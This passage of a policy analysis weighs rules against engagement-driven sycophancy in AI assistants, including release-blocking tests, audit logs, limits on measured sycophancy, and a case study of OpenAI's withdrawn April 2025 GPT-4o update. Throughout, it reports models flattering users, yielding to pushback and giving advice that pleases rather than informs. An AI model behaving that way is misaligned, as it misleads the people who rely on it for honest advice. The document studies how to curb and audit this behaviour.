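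A complete ban on using engagement data would also hide real faults, such as answers so slow that people give up. A milder rule could let companies use the data only to reject versions that do badly. Suppose a company drops the quarter of candidates with the lowest user scores and chooses among the rest on other grounds. If the correlation between user scores and sycophancy is 0.5, sycophancy rises by an expected 0.21 standard deviations per release, compared with 0.71 if the company releases the highest-scoring of eight candidates.

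### Tests that can block a release

After withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI promised to block releases over problems with a model's behavior "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It named hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds, and said testers' impressions could be enough without an exact measurement.

A test of the finished model can catch sycophancy whether it comes from pretraining text, labelers or user data, but it can miss changes made after the test. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in January 2026 the company made GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational by updating its system prompt. A rule that required tests only for new weights wouldn't have covered that update.

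An auditor would need the test questions, the scores, a record of every exception, and proof that the company had set the pass mark before seeing the results. A company could still set a lenient mark or train its candidate models on the test until passing meant little. It could also release whichever passing model users liked best, which would tend to push sycophancy up toward the limit the test allows.

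Nobody outside OpenAI enforces its promise, and Meta's ads suggest that outside enforcement matters. Meta's settlement covered housing ads, and the company voluntarily extended its new system to job and credit ads. When Imana and colleagues tested an ad for a hair product, the system changed the audience much less under the job and credit labels. The audience was 60% to 65% Black without the system, 55% to 60% when the ad was labeled as a job or credit ad, and about 43% to 44% when it was labeled as a housing ad.

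### Open logs and separate responsibilities

A rule could require companies to log every user test, recording which versions they compared, what they measured, what they found and who made the decision. The log would help auditors enforce other rules, though it would not forbid anything itself. It would also show whether the versions users preferred tended to be more sycophantic, which is the evidence missing from the dispute over substitution.

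Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists questions one could answer from such a log. One is whether a company has compared sycophantic and non-sycophantic behavior to measure the effect on growth, retention or paid subscriptions. Another is who authorized each release.

Auditors would need more access than the reviewer of Meta's ads had. Meta proposed and paid that reviewer, Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse received totals from Meta and checked the calculations, but it didn't run ads of its own. Auditors of an assistant should be able to see individual results, run their own tests and examine earlier versions of the model. Earlier versions could help an auditor with limited time find a model's weak points much faster. Huang and Cai used the previous training stage of the open model Tülu 3 70B to pick questions, and 90% of those questions were among the ones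 on which the final model yielded most to pressure. When they used a related model instead, only about half were.

A company could bypass the log by testing informally or relying on a public leaderboard. It could also use labelers, who aren't part of any user test, to learn what users enjoy.

Three former federal officials at Georgetown also want to change who makes the decisions. In proposals published by Georgetown Law (2025) that November, they called on companies to separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety. Each company would name the executives responsible for sycophancy, document who approved each release, and stop rewarding executives for design choices that increase retention but reduce safety. The officials also proposed independent audits and recalls of products that companies can't make safe.

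This approach weakens the motive behind every route by which engagement pressure can return inside a company, but it doesn't prohibit any of them. An auditor would need to see pay plans and find out who can veto a release and how often safety staff have overruled the people responsible for growth. But a veto means little if the person who holds it reports to the head of the product. Employees who own shares also benefit from growth, whatever their bonuses depend on.

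The Georgetown researchers doubted that companies would adopt such measures voluntarily. In a December 2025 letter, dozens of state attorneys general repeated the researchers' wording about revenue and safety, but Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* notes that such letters have no legal force.

### Limits on measured sycophancy

A regulator could instead limit how often an assistant may be sycophantic, whatever the cause. If compliance tests used the live product with memory turned on and realistic user histories, the limit would apply to almost every route by which engagement pressure can return. Auditors could do much of this testing with ordinary accounts, and Parikh's tests of 60 models suggest that auditors could cover the whole market.

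Choosing the test is the hard part. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compares two common tests, one in which the user states an opinion and one in which the user disputes the model's answer. Models' rankings on the two were almost unrelated, so a company could pass one and fail the other. Results also depend on the questions chosen. A user's mildly expressed opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on questions where the model was close to undecided than on those where it was certain. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that moving one element of a benchmark's wording from the user's objection to the original question reversed the measured difference between two models.

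Meta's settlement also shows how a company can meet a numerical target without achieving the target's purpose. The settlement counted views of an ad rather than the number of people who saw it, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have counted as perfectly balanced. An assistant that always flattered 2% of its users and never flattered anyone else would have an average rate of about 2%. Regulators would have to measure how it treats different kinds of users, not just its average rate.

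The settlement also counted large and small ads equally. Using data on political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that exempting the largest 19% of ads could exempt 79% of views. Similarly, if a rule on sycophancy required companies to pass most tests, a company could comply while failing those about relationships or health, where flattery may do the most harm.

The settlement also did not prevent Meta from reducing everyone's access. With the new system, the researchers' ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average for the same budget. An assistant could similarly lower its sycophancy score by contradicting users who are right, so a limit on sycophancy should also count unwarranted disagreement.

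Limiting only warm or flattering language would miss much of the problem. WTOP News' *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users, says new study* (2026) quotes Cinoo Lee, a coauthor of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, as saying that making the answers sound more neutral while keeping their content "made no difference". The results depended on what the AI told people about their actions.

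### Measuring whether users are better off

Companies could also choose models by whether users are better off months later. This would influence any choice they base on results, including releases, prompts and memory. It would affect pretraining and labeling only if companies changed them in response to the results.

Such effects are hard to detect. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to social media ranking usually move measures of well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 6,300 survey responses per version, and detecting 0.01 takes about 157,000. Large AI companies could collect that many, but at the pace of GPT-4o's updates, results from a six-month study would often arrive after a newer version had replaced the one studied.

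Auditors would need the survey's wording, the individual responses and a record of who didn't reply. The wording of a question affects how people answer, so a company could try several versions and keep the most favorable. Users who have been misled may also sincerely say they are satisfied. Specific questions would probably work better than general ones. For example, the company could ask people a month later whether they regret a decision they made after talking with the assistant.

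### Which routes each rule covers

In this table, "yes" means a rule restricts a route, exposes it to auditors or limits its results. "Depends" means the answer depends on how regulators write the rule or how a company applies it.

| Route | Wide ban | No engagement data in release decisions | Blocking tests | Open logs | Separate revenue goals | Sycophancy limit | Welfare measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
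| Pretraining text and older models' answers | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Depends |
| Labelers and AI judges | No | No | Yes | No | Depends | Yes | Depends |
| Training on user data | Yes | No | Yes | Depends | Depends | Yes | Depends |
| User tests and public votes | No | Yes | Yes | Depends | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System prompts | No | Depends | Depends | Yes | Depends | Yes | Yes |
| Memory, reranking and routing | Depends | No | Depends | Yes | Depends | Depends | Yes |
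| Users' choice among products | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |

### The April 2025 release under each rule

Either training ban would have kept OpenAI from building HH, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, the way it did. But suppose OpenAI had already built it and only the rules about release were different.

Keeping engagement data out of the decision would probably, but not certainly, have stopped the release of HH. Even without the good response from users, managers would have had to weigh testers' doubts against good results on automated tests.

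A sycophancy test that could block a release would probably have stopped this one too, since users noticed the flattery almost at once. OpenAI later promised to let testers' impressions block a release. That policy might have been enough without such a test, but only if managers had taken a vague complaint about tone seriously.

A log could have stopped HH only if an auditor had read it before the release. Afterward, it could have shown whether staff had identified the problem as sycophancy, which OpenAI and its employees disagree about.

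Separating revenue from safety at OpenAI could have stopped the release if the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had held a veto, but it would have changed little if the team could only advise.

A legal limit on sycophancy would have stopped HH if a regulator had required a test before release. If regulators had tested only products already on the market, OpenAI would have withdrawn HH before they finished testing. The limit might have mattered more for GG, the milder version that stayed in use after the public complaints.

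Measures of long-term welfare could not have stopped HH, which was withdrawn within days. They might have provided evidence against GG or later versions of GPT-4o, which people used for months.

### Why users' choice remains

Each of these rules changes what one company does, but its users can still leave. In the earlier example of two flattering companies, a rule that made only one of them neutral would cut its share from 50% to 45%. That company would have a reason to weaken the rule or find a way around it, and the people who left would still get a flattering assistant.

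If the same limit applies to both companies, neither loses users to the other by obeying it. They can still compete on accuracy, speed and price. They will also compete on how pleasant their assistants are within the limit, so if the limit is weak, both may end up flattering users as much as it allows.

A market-wide standard would also have gaps, since some people could use foreign services or run open models on their own computers, and others might ask their assistant to flatter them. A standard for default behavior would still let users ask for flattery while protecting those who never change a setting. It would have to cover companion apps as well as general assistants, since people could otherwise switch from one to the other. The attorneys general took this broader approach when they wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Replika and Chai AI. According to the Pennsylvania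 Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, they asked all 13 to adopt safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings.

Regulators could also publish every product's results on the same set of sycophancy tests. This would help people who want honest advice and might otherwise mistake flattery for objectivity, but it wouldn't stop anyone from choosing a flattering assistant.
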